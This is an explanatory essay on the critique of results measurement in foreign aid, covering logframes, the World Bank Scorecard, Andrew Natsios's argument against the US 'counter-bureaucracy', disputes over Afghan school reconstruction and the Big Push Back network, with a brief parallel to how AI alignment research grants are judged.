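# The critique of results measurement in aid: the counter-bureaucracy, the politics of evidence and the parallel with alignment grants

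## How aid agencies plan, count and report results

Foreign aid is money, goods and expertise that governments give to poorer countries to improve life there. Since about 2000, most large donors have tried to plan, fund and judge aid by stated and measured results, such as the number of children vaccinated or the months cut from a court case, an approach known as the results agenda. Around 2010, people who had spent much of their careers in aid began to attack this agenda. In *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), Andrew Natsios, a former head of USAID, which was then the main US aid agency, blamed the US government's own oversight bodies. In *The Politics of Results and Struggles over Value and Meaning* (2015), Rosalind Eyben, a researcher at Britain's Institute of Development Studies, blamed the power of donors to decide what counts as a result. Funders of AI alignment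 research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, face a similar difficulty because their grants also pay for slow and uncertain work, and the easiest things to ask for in a progress report are papers, benchmark scores and headcounts.

### Who pays, who does the work and who checks

Aid money comes from taxpayers. A parliament approves it, a ministry or agency turns it into programmes, and other organisations usually carry them out. In the American case, Natsios writes, these were often contractors, universities and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They may hire local organisations in turn, so there can be several contracts between a taxpayer and a village clinic, and the clinic's patients are not party to any of them. Governments also send some aid through the World Bank, which lends or grants money to poorer countries, whose own ministries then run the projects.

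Reports go back up the same path, from local partner to contractor to agency to minister to parliament. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) plans to spend £6.071 billion on aid programmes in 2026-27, according to a minister's written answer in the UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026). The ministry publishes its spending plans in one annual report and accounts, and the final spending in the next. The National Audit Office's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office 2025-26* (2026) reviews the ministry's finances and performance. A separate watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), looks only at aid. Members of Parliament also question ministers in person, and the transcript of one session, the International Development Committee's *The work of the Minister for International Development* (2026), contains 78 questions.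 The United States has its own overseers, and Natsios's complaint is about them.

Nearly all of this is upward accountability, meaning accountability to funders. The OECD's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024), the field's standard dictionary, also defines community accountability, in which funders and project staff answer to the people a project affects. Those people do not vote in the donor's elections and cannot cancel the contract.

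### One project through a logframe

The usual planning document for an aid project is the logical framework, or logframe. *The logical framework* (2015), a guide from INTRAC, a British organisation that trains and advises charities, calls it the best known and most hotly debated planning tool in international development.

The logical framework came out of USAID's attempt to fix its project evaluations. In 1969 the agency hired consultants to find out what was wrong with them, and the consultants' own manual, Practical Concepts Incorporated's *The Logical Framework* (1979), lists what they found. Objectives were too vague to check. Managers justified their projects by the ultimate benefits but would not take responsibility for those benefits, because too much lay outside their control, so they ended up accountable for nothing. Evaluators had no agreed target and relied on their own ideas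 of good and bad, so evaluations turned into arguments.

The remedy was the logframe, a one-page table with four rows and four columns. The rows, from the bottom up, are inputs, outputs, purpose and goal. In each row the planner describes that level, gives an indicator, names the source of the data and lists the assumptions on which the next level depends. The planner is guessing that the inputs will produce the outputs, and that the outputs will in turn achieve the purpose. The consultants who invented the logframe held the manager fully responsible for outputs, but for the purpose they required only what a reasonable person would do. They did not think a manager should be punished when good outputs failed to produce the hoped-for change.

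Agencies today mostly use a results chain with five levels: inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. "Outcome" roughly replaces the old "purpose", and "impact" the old "goal". INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024) warns that agencies do not define or apply the terms consistently. In the OECD's version, outputs are what the project team produces and controls, outcomes are the short- and medium-term effects of those outputs, and impacts are the longer-term effects.

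Suppose, then, that a donor spends $20 million over five years on the courts of a country where an ordinary contract dispute takes three years to decide. (The project and its figures are invented.)

| Level | In the court project | Indicator | Can anyone count it within a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $20 million, foreign advisers, computers | Money spent against budget | Yes, every month |
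| Activities | Teaching judges, installing a case-tracking system, drafting new rules of procedure | Courses held, courts equipped | Yes |
| Outputs | 400 trained judges, 60 courts with working case-tracking, a finished draft of the rules | Judges who pass the final test, courts that log every case | Mostly |
| Outcome | Courts decide cases faster, and according to law | Days from filing to judgment, share of rulings overturned on appeal | No; two to four years |
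| Impact | People and firms trust the courts, and officials obey them | Share of disputes that people bring to court, share of rulings against the state that officials carry out | No; perhaps ten years, with many other causes at work |

The assumptions lie between the output row and the outcome row. Trained judges will speed up the courts only if they stay in their posts, the government keeps paying the clerks, and lawyers who profit from delay lose some of their means of causing it. The project team controls none of these conditions. Practical Concepts Incorporated advised planners to write assumptions that someone could check. In the manual's sample rice project, "rainfall supply adequate" becomes ten inches of rain between May and October each year. The court planner might write that four in five of the trained judges will still be on the bench after three years.

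The outcome indicator can worsen for a year or two in a court that is improving. If disputes take three years, almost no case filed after the training will have ended by the first annual report. A court that works hard on its backlog will report that its average case is getting longer, because it is closing its oldest files, while a court that picks out the easy new cases will report an improvement. The OECD cautions that any indicator is only approximate and needs interpretation even when the measurement is accurate, and here the interpretation requires someone who knows the courts.

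A vaccination campaign has much less of this trouble. The team can count the vaccinated children by the end of the week, and because medical trials have already established what the vaccine does, the count is also decent evidence of the outcome. Natsios classes immunisation and bed nets as delivery of goods and services. He separates them from building institutions and reforming policy, which need the consent of the host country's leaders and usually take much longer. The court project combines institution building with some policy reform.

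### Audit, monitoring, evaluation and research

People who argue about "measurement" in aid may have any of four activities in mind, and the arguments for and against each are different.

A financial audit checks whether money was spent as the law and the rules allow. The court project's auditor would go through tenders, invoices and payrolls, and could sign off the accounts without judging whether justice had improved. But "audit" can also mean a performance audit, which the OECD distinguishes from this kind of work and which assesses relevance, efficiency and effectiveness.

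Performance monitoring compares progress with the plan while a project is running. Project staff count the judges who have passed the test, compare the number with the target of 400, and find out in March that the northern courts are behind. Monitoring is quick and fairly cheap, and a manager can act on the results. But if cases do speed up, monitoring cannot establish why. The government may have appointed more judges, or a recession may have cut the number of new disputes.

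An impact evaluation is meant to settle that question by estimating what would have happened without the project. The evaluator might choose 30 of the 60 courts by lot to get the case-tracking software first, then compare the two groups three years later. This works for the software but not for the new rules of procedure, which come into force in every court on the same day and so leave no comparison group in the country. The OECD also accepts non-experimental methods, but notes that some people reserve the term "impact evaluation" for studies with an explicit comparison of this sort.

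Research on what works has a wider aim than judging one project. A researcher wants to know whether case-tracking shortens trials in general, in which legal systems, and why. To find out, they draw on many evaluations and a good deal of law and history. The main users of this research are people planning the next project somewhere else.

Agencies mix these activities. According to the Independent Evaluation Group's *FY27 IEG Work Program Budget*, the World Bank's evaluators check the Bank's self-evaluations of individual projects and also run larger studies of a theme or a country. An outside check makes a project's self-reported results more trustworthy, but it does not estimate what the project caused. The court project could pass its audit, train its 400 judges and pass the outside check of its final report, while the courts that had received the software were still no faster than the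 30 that were waiting for it.

### How the results agenda spread

INTRAC traces the logframe to military planning and then to NASA. Practical Concepts Incorporated, the firm that built the tool for USAID, gives a slightly different history, in which its staff borrowed from what managers had learned on early satellite launches and the Polaris submarine. USAID tested the logframe in 1970 and introduced it in 30 country programmes during 1970 and 1971. Canada's aid agency ran its own test in 1974 and decided in 1975 to use the logframe worldwide.

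The bigger change came after 2000, when results became a goal for whole agencies as well as a heading in project plans. Eyben is a party to the dispute, but the steps in Eyben's chronology are matters of public record:

- **2002.** Governments met at Monterrey in Mexico to discuss the financing of development. Talk of "results" spread widely through the aid world afterwards, and in 2003 the donor governments that sit on the OECD's Development Assistance Committee set up a joint body on managing for results.
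- **2005.** Donors and recipient governments endorsed the Paris Declaration on aid effectiveness, with results as one of its five pillars. Most of the committee's members went on to write strategies for results-based management.
- **2008.** Norway and Britain funded a World Bank trust fund for health that brought in payment by results, under which a donor pays only after someone has verified the agreed results.
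- **2010.** After a change of government, Britain's Department for International Development (DFID), then a separate ministry, introduced the "business case", a written justification for each programme. It also revised its logframe again, having already made baseline figures compulsory.
- **2011.** DFID announced the results it would deliver by 2015, among them schooling for 11 million children. Switzerland published a primer with a revised logframe of its own. Late in the year the heads of seven countries' aid agencies issued a joint statement with an emphasis on results, shortly before a conference on development effectiveness at Busan in South Korea.

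The Dutch government went further than most in adding up results. It required each big international charity it co-funded to produce a single global logframe that combined figures from many partners in many countries.

### What large donors report now

Aid agencies now routinely add up results across their projects. The OECD's *Managing for sustainable development results* describes how an agency combines the monitoring data from its projects and compares the totals with the results it expected as an organisation. The figures in an agency's annual report therefore come from project monitoring sheets.

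The World Bank's Scorecard, the most prominent example, lists 22 headline indicators for the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. Most show both the result achieved so far and the result expected. Lisandro Martin, director of the Bank's outcomes department, gave some of the 2026 figures this October in *Jobs are the test of change*.

| Indicator | Achieved, 2025 | Expected, as of 2025 | Achieved, 2026 |
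|---|---|---|---|
| Students supported with better education | 325 million | 406 million | 326.6 million |
| People receiving quality health services | 379 million | 467 million | 615 million |
| People given access to electricity | 215 million | 576 million | 258.4 million |

All 15 indicators with comparable data have risen since 2024. Martin adds that the Bank is also tracking more of its work, and more precisely, so some of the increase comes from changes in counting. The health figure needs particular care because it grew by more than 60 per cent in a year and exceeded what the Bank had expected a year earlier, while the number of students hardly changed.

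The Bank regards these as measures of outcomes. In the World Bank's *Many paths to jobs*, Martin describes the Scorecard as a way to get beyond celebrating immediate outputs. This is only partly convincing, because 13 of the 22 indicators count people who received or used something, and many of those would be at the output level or just above it on the court project's ladder. Three count countries, for instance those that have raised their tax collections. These come closest to measuring institutional reform, but none covers courts. Martin describes such reform mostly through stories from single countries. In the Marrakech-Safi region of Morocco, advice from the Bank's private-sector arm helped to cut the time the authorities took to pay their contractors from 39 days to 22. This is a real outcome, of the same type as faster judgments, but it is hard to see how it could be combined with a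 count of 615 million patients.

Totals can also mislead about who benefited. The Scorecard's "disability-inclusive" figures count everyone a project serves rather than only the disabled people it reaches, according to *How can the Corporate Scorecard be truly disability inclusive?* by the Bank Information Center, which monitors the Bank.

The Bank has nonetheless been trying to persuade other development banks to adopt the Scorecard as a common system, according to GlobalCapital's *World Bank tries to persuade other MDBs to use its impact Scorecard*. In spring 2026 the banks agreed on a shared approach to measuring jobs, according to IISD's *World Bank IMF Spring Meetings Focus on Jobs Deepen MDB Collaboration* (2026). Under the plan the Bank described in 2025, its own jobs indicator would count people who move into better-paid work as well as jobs created, which is much harder than counting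 grid connections.

The British government merged DFID with the Foreign Office in September 2020 to form the FCDO. Since April 2021 the FCDO has run its programmes under a single rulebook, which ICAI reviewed early on in *The FCDO's Programme Operating Framework*. The current edition, the FCDO's *Programme Operating Framework* (2026), covers the whole life of a programme. British aid is projected to fall from £15.3 billion in 2023 to £8.8 billion in 2027-28, according to ICAI analysis reported in Civil Society's *'Devastating picture' as UK aid expected to fall to historic low*. The development minister, Kirsty McNeill, told the International Development Committee in September 2026 that she would keep to four shifts in how Britain gives aid, one of them "from service delivery to systems support". Systems support is work like the court project, and little of what it achieves is likely to show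 up in a single year's accounts.

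## Natsios's case against the counter-bureaucracy

Natsios ran USAID from 2001 until January 2006. Around 1990 he had headed the agency's disaster relief office and then its humanitarian bureau. He also ran overseas programmes at World Vision, a Christian relief charity that received $344 million in US aid in 2009, according to David Rieff's *Losing Hearts and Minds* in The New Republic. So he had spent American aid money, handed it out and defended it before Congress. By 2010 he believed that the people who check American aid had become more powerful than the people who know how to deliver it.

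He took the word "counter-bureaucracy" from William Gormley, a professor at Georgetown University, who used it for permanent government agencies whose main job is to monitor, criticise and improve other agencies. For USAID, Natsios counts the following:

- the agency's own inspector general, who reports to Congress as well as to the head of USAID;
- the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president;
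- the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress;
- the oversight committees of Congress;
- the special inspectors general for Iraq and Afghanistan;
- an office in the State Department, dating from 2006, that directs foreign aid.

He adds the laws that these bodies enforce, among them 1,977 pages of federal procurement rules.

Nobody designed the counter-bureaucracy as a system. When the president gains a new way of controlling the agencies, Congress soon copies it, and the agencies then answer to both. Each time an audit uncovered a failure, USAID had to add controls. At one point three separate bodies were evaluating its work on Iraqi institutions. In March 2005 the USAID Office of Inspector General published an audit of how the agency had carried out the budget office's reviews of it.

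The overseers also have budgets to defend. Career officers told Natsios that auditors exaggerated waste because they had to show Congress how much they had saved. This is hearsay from the people being audited, but overseers do report their savings. *What We Need to Learn* (2021), a retrospective by the special inspector general for Afghanistan (SIGAR), credits the office with 427 audits, 160 convictions and $3.84 billion in savings.

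Natsios's main complaint is that aid officers get into trouble for breaking a reporting rule but face no legal consequence for never discussing reform with a minister, a judge or a local business owner. He regards those conversations as the central work of development.

### Four kinds of agency

Natsios uses the work of the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose course on bureaucracy he took at Harvard in 1980, to explain why the rules fit USAID so badly. Wilson's 1989 book distinguishes an agency's managers from its "operators", the front-line staff who do its basic work (*Bureaucratic Breakdown*, The Regulatory Review, 2012). Wilson sorts agencies by what their managers can see.

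| Type of agency | Can managers watch the work? | Can they see what came of it? | Natsios's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Social Security Administration |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Workplace safety inspectorate |
| Craft | No | Yes | Army Corps of Engineers |
| Coping | No | No | Police, schools, State Department |

Natsios argues that from the 1990s, successive reforms tried to run the whole of USAID as a production agency, like the Social Security Administration, where a manager can count the pensions paid and check the amounts. USAID has never worked that way, and Natsios calls it a hybrid of craft and coping, depending on the sector. Relief work is craft, because managers are too far away to watch it but can judge it by the death rate in a refugee camp, where more than one death per 10,000 people per day counts as a crisis. An adviser who spends a year talking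 to a justice minister is doing coping work, because managers cannot hear the conversations and may wait years to learn whether they changed anything.

Wilson had warned that managers of production agencies tend to focus on what they can count and neglect the rest, but he did not conclude that coping agencies should go unmeasured. In *The Problem of Defining Agency Success*, Wilson (1993) discussed agencies whose goals are hard to define and was broadly sympathetic to proposals for measuring the performance of police departments. His scheme is good support for the claim that USAID needed different measures for different work, but it gives much less support to the view that there should be no measures.

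### The most measurable, the least transformational

Natsios presents his main claim as a central principle of development theory, that the easier a programme is to measure precisely, the less transformational it is. He calls a programme transformational if it leaves behind stronger local institutions or better policy. Of his three kinds of aid, institution building and policy reform qualify, and service delivery mostly does not.

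Natsios defends the principle by arguing that development aims to build governments, firms and civic groups that can do their jobs after the aid has ended. A donor's own contractors can deliver a service and count the results quickly, while reform has to wait for the host country's leaders. Nobody can tell until the money stops whether an institution will last, so an indicator collected during the project cannot show whether it has achieved its purpose. He concludes that officers under pressure to show results will prefer delivering services to pursuing reform.

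Some reforms have no sensible unit of measurement. USAID paid for the organisation of the two conventions at which Afghans wrote their constitution, with 62 foreign staff and two constitutional scholars, one from Australia and one from Kenya. One could count the delegates or the days, but neither count would measure what the conventions achieved. Natsios asks how anyone would have quantified the Philadelphia convention of 1787, and whether they would have used its length.

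This is too strong as a general law, and his own cases show it. When USAID began to build a network of Afghan health clinics, Natsios asked the agency's health staff how long measurable results would take, and they said six or seven years. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26 per cent since the end of Taliban rule. He also describes the work of Hernando de Soto, the Peruvian economist whose research centre got more than 90 per cent of its budget from USAID for twenty years, and whose work on property rights for the poor set off a worldwide debate. Natsios asks how one measures a debate, but he concedes that when evaluators tested some of de Soto's most powerful findings in the field, not all of the predicted effects appeared, which seems a good reason to have measured them.

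These examples are consistent with a weaker claim, that nobody can measure the most transformational work within a budget year, and this is enough to justify most of what Natsios goes on to propose. But not everyone ranks transformational work above other aid. Cate Rogers, an Australian aid official on leave to study for a doctorate, notes in Devpolicy Blog's *USAID* (2010) that many people doubt aid can transform a country. She cites the economist William Easterly, who wanted donors to give up that ambition and pay for particular tasks that people clearly want done. A donor who agrees with Easterly would see a shift towards vaccines and bed nets as an improvement.

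### From body counts to 1,100 indicators

Natsios begins his history with Robert McNamara, who was president of the Ford Motor Company before he ran the Defense Department in the 1960s. McNamara adopted a planning and budgeting system from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that focused on measured outputs, which in Vietnam included the number of enemy soldiers killed. Colin Powell, who served there, recalled that McNamara concluded after 48 hours in the country that every quantitative measurement showed the United States was winning, although Powell's men could rarely find the enemy. President Johnson extended the system to the whole government, and McNamara took his methods to the World Bank in 1968.

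Natsios places USAID's logframe in the same family of systems but does not condemn it. He complains that later reformers kept reinventing it because they did not know it existed. The connection here rests more on resemblance than on evidence that one system led to the next.

Herbert Beckington, a retired Marine general who was USAID's inspector general from 1977 to 1994, is a more direct link. He told the *Washington Post* that the agency's white-collar crime rate was higher than downtown Detroit's. His auditors reported missed deadlines, slow projects and missing paperwork as waste and mismanagement, but Natsios considers these a normal part of development. Natsios argues that a poor country whose ministries could finish projects on time with their files in order would not need the aid, and that a project that runs exactly to schedule has probably left local people out. Beckington's investigators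 once led two senior officers away in handcuffs, and Natsios thinks the published photographs did more than anything else to turn the agency towards compliance.

For three of those years Natsios was running relief operations in civil wars, where money was hard to trace. He expected the same treatment, but it never came. He later decided that Beckington had spared relief because it was popular, fast and visible, with results that anyone could measure. This is about the closest the essay comes to a controlled comparison, since one inspector general was looking at two kinds of work in one agency. But relief was both more popular and easier to measure than development, so we cannot tell which of these differences protected it.

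In 1993 Congress passed the Government Performance and Results Act, which required every federal agency to write a strategic plan, set performance goals and report on them. Agencies had until 1999 to comply fully, but USAID did not wait. Its head, Brian Atwood, was fighting a plan to merge it into the State Department, and hoped to prove to Congress with hard numbers that aid worked. Phyllis Dichter-Forbes, the officer in charge of the reform, found her model in a best-seller that the man next to her was reading on a flight to Nepal. The book argued that companies should rebuild themselves around the customer. USAID's customers were in theory people in poor countries, but Natsios writes that in practice its customer was the counter-bureaucracy.

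By the 1996 fiscal year USAID's country missions had to report every year against a set of indicators, and staff recall a demand for data accurate to about one per cent. A former senior budget official told Natsios that the agency had taken "a double or triple dose" of the act and put numbers on things where numbers made no sense. Atwood was proud of the system but agrees that it went too far. He says that by its second year inspectors general were using it to shut down programmes that had not worked in the short term, and wanted six-monthly goals for work that needed five or ten years. Researchers at George Mason University ranked USAID first of 24 agencies for its performance reports, but its critics still said that it could not show results.

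The overseers don't seem to deserve all the blame for this. The act's architects say they left agencies considerable freedom to choose their own indicators, and other agencies under the same law took on less measurement. Natsios argues that USAID had too few allies in Washington to resist, which would make its political weakness at least as important as the law.

In the same years, USAID laid off 404 senior career officers and closed 26 missions. By 2001 it had six engineers and 16 agriculture experts, down from hundreds in the 1980s. Natsios attributes the cuts to the act together with President Clinton's wider campaign to shrink the government. But the act required plans and reports, and the promise to cut jobs came from Clinton's election campaign. Because USAID lost experts just as it took on new reporting duties, the essay offers no way to separate the damage done by the cuts from the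 damage done by the reporting.

Under President George W. Bush, the budget office began rating individual programmes with a questionnaire, the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), to guide budgets. Natsios, who was then running USAID, saw no improvement in management or budgeting, since politics still decided where most of the money went. Weeks after he left, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced a new aid office in the State Department. Its first director, Randall Tobias, had run the drug company Eli Lilly and then PEPFAR, the heavily measured US programme against AIDS. The office produced 400 standard indicators for foreign aid, and by 2010 there were 1,100.

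The case for central direction was reasonable. More than twenty other departments and agencies had aid programmes, and they often did not know what the others were doing. Stewart Patrick, a research fellow at the Center for Global Development, which later published Natsios's essay, welcomed the reform as a serious first step towards discipline. Natsios grants that the new databases let officials see at a click how much USAID was spending on a programme, and wishes he had had them.

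Natsios strongly objects to the closure of the Center for Development Information and Evaluation, which Tobias abolished after budget cuts had weakened it. Its evaluators used to ask people whether a programme had helped them. In one review they interviewed hundreds of farmers in Asia about the agricultural advisers USAID had introduced there. A large majority said the advisers were no help, and USAID ended the scheme.

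### Spending speed

The practice Natsios calls perhaps the most destructive of all measured how fast agencies spent money, not what results they achieved. On the first Tuesday of each month, from the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq until he wrote, officials from the budget office and the National Security Council asked the Pentagon, the State Department and USAID for their rate of spending, which USAID staff called the burn rate.

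The rate of spending measures inputs, the bottom row of the logframe, and the easiest way to raise it is to leave local people out. Afghan officials who have a say in a project will debate it, change it and delay it, whereas a large American contractor can start spending almost at once. Senior aid officers objected in meetings, without effect. Natsios adds that some officials in the Obama administration wanted USAID to route all its money through local institutions while also spending faster and passing more audits, and that no agency could do all of this.

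Eleven years later SIGAR, the special inspector general for Afghanistan and one of the bodies on Natsios's list, reached much the same verdict. Drawing on more than 760 interviews, it found that officials had judged agencies by the number of projects completed and dollars spent, and seldom by whether anyone still used what the agencies had built. It also found that the pressure to spend quickly had fed corruption and favoured short-term projects, and that the effort resembled twenty one-year reconstructions. One of SIGAR's endnotes cites Natsios's essay, so its verdict is not wholly independent of his, but it rests on far more evidence than that essay.

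SIGAR disagrees with Natsios about how much measuring was going on. Its investigators found too little monitoring and evaluation, and too few staff to do either. Officials could call a project successful because it had completed its tasks, whether or not it served any larger purpose. Natsios also wanted more evaluation, so he could accept much of this, but the findings do not fit his picture of an agency that counted everything. In its last report, issued before the closing date of 31 January 2026 set by Congress, SIGAR (2026) still described "serious systemic issues" with the reconstruction.

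The burn rate also explains how supporters of the results agenda could welcome the essay. Nancy Birdsall, then president of the Center for Global Development, wrote the foreword to Natsios's essay and used it to recommend Cash on Delivery Aid, her own version of payment by results. She advised measuring results instead of inputs and letting recipient countries work out how to achieve them. Natsios would agree about the inputs, but he has much less faith that anyone can verify the results in time.

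### The argument over Afghan schools

In September 2002 the US government began a programme to build and repair schools and clinics in Afghanistan, where decades of fighting had damaged or destroyed eight schools in ten. USAID hired an American engineering firm, Louis Berger, and the US military built schools of its own. The two then quarrelled over how to judge progress in education. According to Natsios, the Pentagon wanted to count school buildings, while USAID wanted to track children in school, the share who were girls, textbooks in classrooms, and trained teachers who were on the payroll and turning up for work.

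Both sides wanted numbers but disagreed about which row of the logframe they should come from. Natsios admits that USAID's numbers were also of limited use. They did not measure whether the children were learning, or whether the education ministry could run the schools once the foreigners had left.

Natsios says that what the military and USAID each measured shaped how they built schools. The military built quickly when friendly tribal chiefs asked for schools, without arranging for teachers or books. Many of these buildings never got teachers and ended up being used for other purposes. USAID fell behind schedule because it consulted villagers, had the ministry approve each site and required Berger to hire Afghan builders. Natsios's source for what happened to the military's schools is an email from one USAID officer who had worked alongside the troops.

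Two *Washington Post* reporters had told the story differently in November 2005, in an investigation that CorpWatch's *AFGHANISTAN* reprints. Officials had planned as many as 1,000 schools and clinics by the end of 2004. By September 2004 the main USAID programme, worth $73 million, had finished 100, most of them repairs to existing buildings, and it finished only about 40 more over the next year. Engineers had designed roofs to survive earthquakes, but critics complained that the roofs were too heavy to lift without a crane. A lighter design collapsed under snow at a school in Moqor, and Berger then had to replace 22 roofs and strengthen 67 others.

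Berger received regular reports on the programme but did not have enough people to read them. Marshall Perry, its manager for the programme, recalled 158 progress reports arriving every month, one for each site, with news of crumbling cement and buildings in the wrong place. He asked for 50 Afghan engineers and 15 Western monitors, and got 30 engineers and seven or eight monitors.

Patrick Fine, who headed USAID's Afghan mission, wrote a confidential memo in October 2004 that supports both sides. He wrote that the targets came from "back-of-the-envelope calculations outside USAID" and then caught on in Washington until the agency had to meet them. This closely resembles the disorder Natsios describes. But Fine also wrote that poor design was central to the problems, and that USAID had started without a plan for checking quality or enough staff to do it. A year later he told the *Post* that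 his thinking had changed and that the programme had been highly successful. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Audit of USAID/Afghanistan's School and Clinic Reconstruction Program* (2005) made three recommendations, and the mission agreed on a response to each. Good development practice may explain some of the delay, but not the problems with the roofs.

When the *Post* asked Natsios about this in 2005, he answered with numbers, as most agency heads under attack would have. He said that the real target was 533 buildings, and that the critics had left out 69 buildings from an earlier programme, along with 1,100 classrooms and 311 refurbished clinics from others.

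Events after the handover justify his worry about institutions, though they also reflect poorly on USAID's method. In a later review for the USAID Office of Inspector General, the accounting firm KPMG found poor maintenance, too few staff and missing furniture in the programme's schools and clinics. The Afghan government was by then responsible for all three. KPMG could not tell whether defects in the buildings came from the original work or from neglect. USAID had accepted delay partly so that the ministries could take over, but they had not managed to do so in these buildings.

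The counter-bureaucracy's preferred indicators also had weaknesses. According to New America's *Here Are Six Costly Failures from America's Longest War* (2017), the reporter Azmat Khan found that 1,100 schools that officials had listed as active in 2011 were not operating by 2015. Their teachers were still drawing salaries, so a count of teachers on the payroll would not have shown that the schools weren't operating.

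### Eight effects and their causes

Natsios lists eight perverse effects of the counter-bureaucracy. They have several different causes, and this matters for the cure.

The work of complying with USAID's rules causes three of the problems Natsios describes. A $1 million grant to a small charity takes USAID as much administrative work as a $20 million contract with a large firm, so an agency short of staff signs the contract. Few local organisations can follow the procurement rules, so the money goes to a firm such as Bechtel instead of an Iraqi company. Contractors and charities must also hire people to account for every dollar, which raises their overheads, and USAID's own officers have less time to run programmes.

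A bad audit or a failed programme can end an officer's career, however well designed the programme was, so fear also leads officers to avoid new partners and untried methods.

Natsios also criticises the power that compliance staff hold inside USAID. Ken Schofield, a former mission director, estimated that at least a third of the agency's officers had compliance jobs. Accountants, lawyers and procurement officers were rising to run missions, and they increasingly chose which organisations USAID would work with. One senior officer explained the promotion of lawyers sympathetically, saying they know how far one can bend the rules for the sake of good development work without getting into trouble.

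The remaining two come from the demand for quick, countable results. Service delivery displaces institution building and policy reform, and the usual length of a programme falls from ten years to one. Natsios gave in to this pressure himself, in what he now calls a capitulation. In 2005 he promised the White House that if USAID were given control of a new $1.2 billion malaria programme, he would run it on the centralised, measurable model of PEPFAR. He also signed a memo setting aside the agency's traditional practice.

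Only these last two effects, and part of the lost staff time, depend on measuring results. The rest would follow from procurement law and financial audit even without indicators. The phrase people remember from the essay, "obsessive measurement disorder", describes a fairly small part of Natsios's complaint.

Natsios found no earlier research on what compliance does to American aid. He bases his claims about causes on his own experience, colleagues' interviews and emails, and US budget figures. These insiders, many of whom he names, are good witnesses to how pressure works in an office, but they are less reliable about what would have happened without it, and most had spent years under that pressure themselves.

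The essay has no comparison group, although Europe might have provided one. Natsios writes that no European aid agency is as heavily regulated as USAID, and that health has become the favourite sector of most donors in Europe and Canada as well as the United States. If agencies with lighter oversight also moved towards health, American oversight cannot be the whole reason. Natsios himself gives another reason, which is that the public and its representatives like programmes that save sick children, and no lobby opposes them. Elsewhere he says that many European agencies also suffer from layers of oversight. That would help the causal argument, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the American system is exceptional.

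### What he would keep and what he would change

Natsios thinks Beckington was right about the risks of spending money in countries with weak institutions, and he would protect three of the inspector general's four tasks: auditing the accounts, investigating theft and fraud, and checking whether the agency's accounting and procurement systems leave openings for either. He objects to the fourth, the programme audit, in which auditors judge whether a programme has met its objectives. For USAID, he would abolish these audits, along with the GAO's programme evaluations, the PART reviews and the State Department's indicators.

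In their place he wants separate methods for his three kinds of aid. USAID would still use numbers to measure much of service delivery. Policy reform, institution building and some services would get field impact evaluations like those the abolished centre used to do, in which a team interviews the intended beneficiaries of one type of programme in several countries. The evaluators would work in the inspector general's office to keep them independent, but they would be development specialists. USAID would negotiate exemptions from quantitative measurement for work such as research centres, scholarships and conflict prevention.

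He also asks for money to develop better indicators where they might be possible. He points out that health programmes have good ones because Congress paid for USAID to develop them. The request is sensible, but it weakens his central principle a little. If health is easy to measure partly because someone spent years working out how, some of the difficulty of measuring other fields may come from neglect.

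Decisions would move down to the lowest level at which people have the information to make them, as Wilson recommended. A technically trained USAID officer would design a project and run it from start to finish during one posting. An impact evaluation would then count towards the officer's promotion and bonus, with allowance for events outside the officer's control. Careers would depend on whether the project had worked rather than on avoiding a bad audit. But Natsios also insists that institutions take many years to change and that results often appear after the funding has ended. Few officers stay in one country for ten years, so an evaluation when they leave would come too early for the programmes he wants to protect.

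He also wants much simpler procurement rules, and complains that Congress exempted the military's provincial aid teams in Afghanistan from the existing rules while USAID had to follow them in the same war. But by his own account the military built schools without teachers, so lighter rules alone do not produce patient work with local institutions, though they may be necessary for it.

Natsios would judge aid programmes in places such as Iraq, Pakistan and Yemen entirely by political standards instead of development ones, such as whether they win over the population or keep a warlord's support. Rieff, who admires the essay, objects in The New Republic that these two aims conflict, because honest local institutions might win over ordinary Afghans, and paying warlords undermines those institutions.

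A reader who commented on Devpolicy Blog's post pointed out a larger gap, which is that Natsios never explains what his new measures of institution building would be. Rogers agreed, and added that Natsios says little about USAID's own poor record of setting targets, which helped bring in the overseers. Interviews with beneficiaries worked for the agricultural advisers because the farmers had met them and knew whether the advice was good. In the court project, a trader with a contract dispute could tell an evaluator whether the judge was quick and seemed fair, but not whether foreign training had contributed.

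## The Big Push Back and the politics of evidence

Natsios blamed specific offices, which a president or Congress could in principle have restrained. While he was writing, people working in European aid were making similar complaints about agencies that had no counter-bureaucracy on the American scale. They thought the problem was that funders decide what counts as a result, and almost everyone further down the funding chain accepts their definition.

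### From Push Back to Push Forward

The movement grew out of a conference on evaluation in the Netherlands in May 2010. Eyben and Guijt recall in *Introduction*, the first chapter of the book the movement later produced, that the conference arose from a worry that advocates of certain kinds of impact evaluation had captured the word "rigour". But most participants talked about methods and said little about whether funders would leave them room to use those methods.

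Eyben thought this was the more important question. She had been chief social development adviser at DFID before becoming a researcher, so, like Natsios, she was criticising a system she had worked in. Her concept note that September, *The Political and Ideological Context of Assessing and Reporting* (Eyben, 2010), described agencies as narrowing their learning and accountability to "bureaucratic-driven counting". On 22 September about seventy practitioners and researchers met at the Institute of Development Studies (IDS) under the name the Big Push Back. According to *The Big Push Back (and push forward)* (MandE News, 2010), they feared that funders would soon support only programmes designed to deliver easily measurable results, whether or not these led to lasting change in people's lives.

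In April 2011 Eyben and her co-founder Irene Guijt relaunched the group as the Big Push Forward. Chris Roche, Cathy Shutt and Brendan Whitty joined them as conveners a few months later. IDS's *The Big Push Forward* describes the group as an informal international network that IDS hosted and several donors supported. Over the next two years it held meetings and workshops in at least eight countries. In Melbourne in October 2011, sixty people, including some from the Australian government's aid agency, discussed whether the same worries applied in Australia (Roche 2011, *The Big Push forward*).

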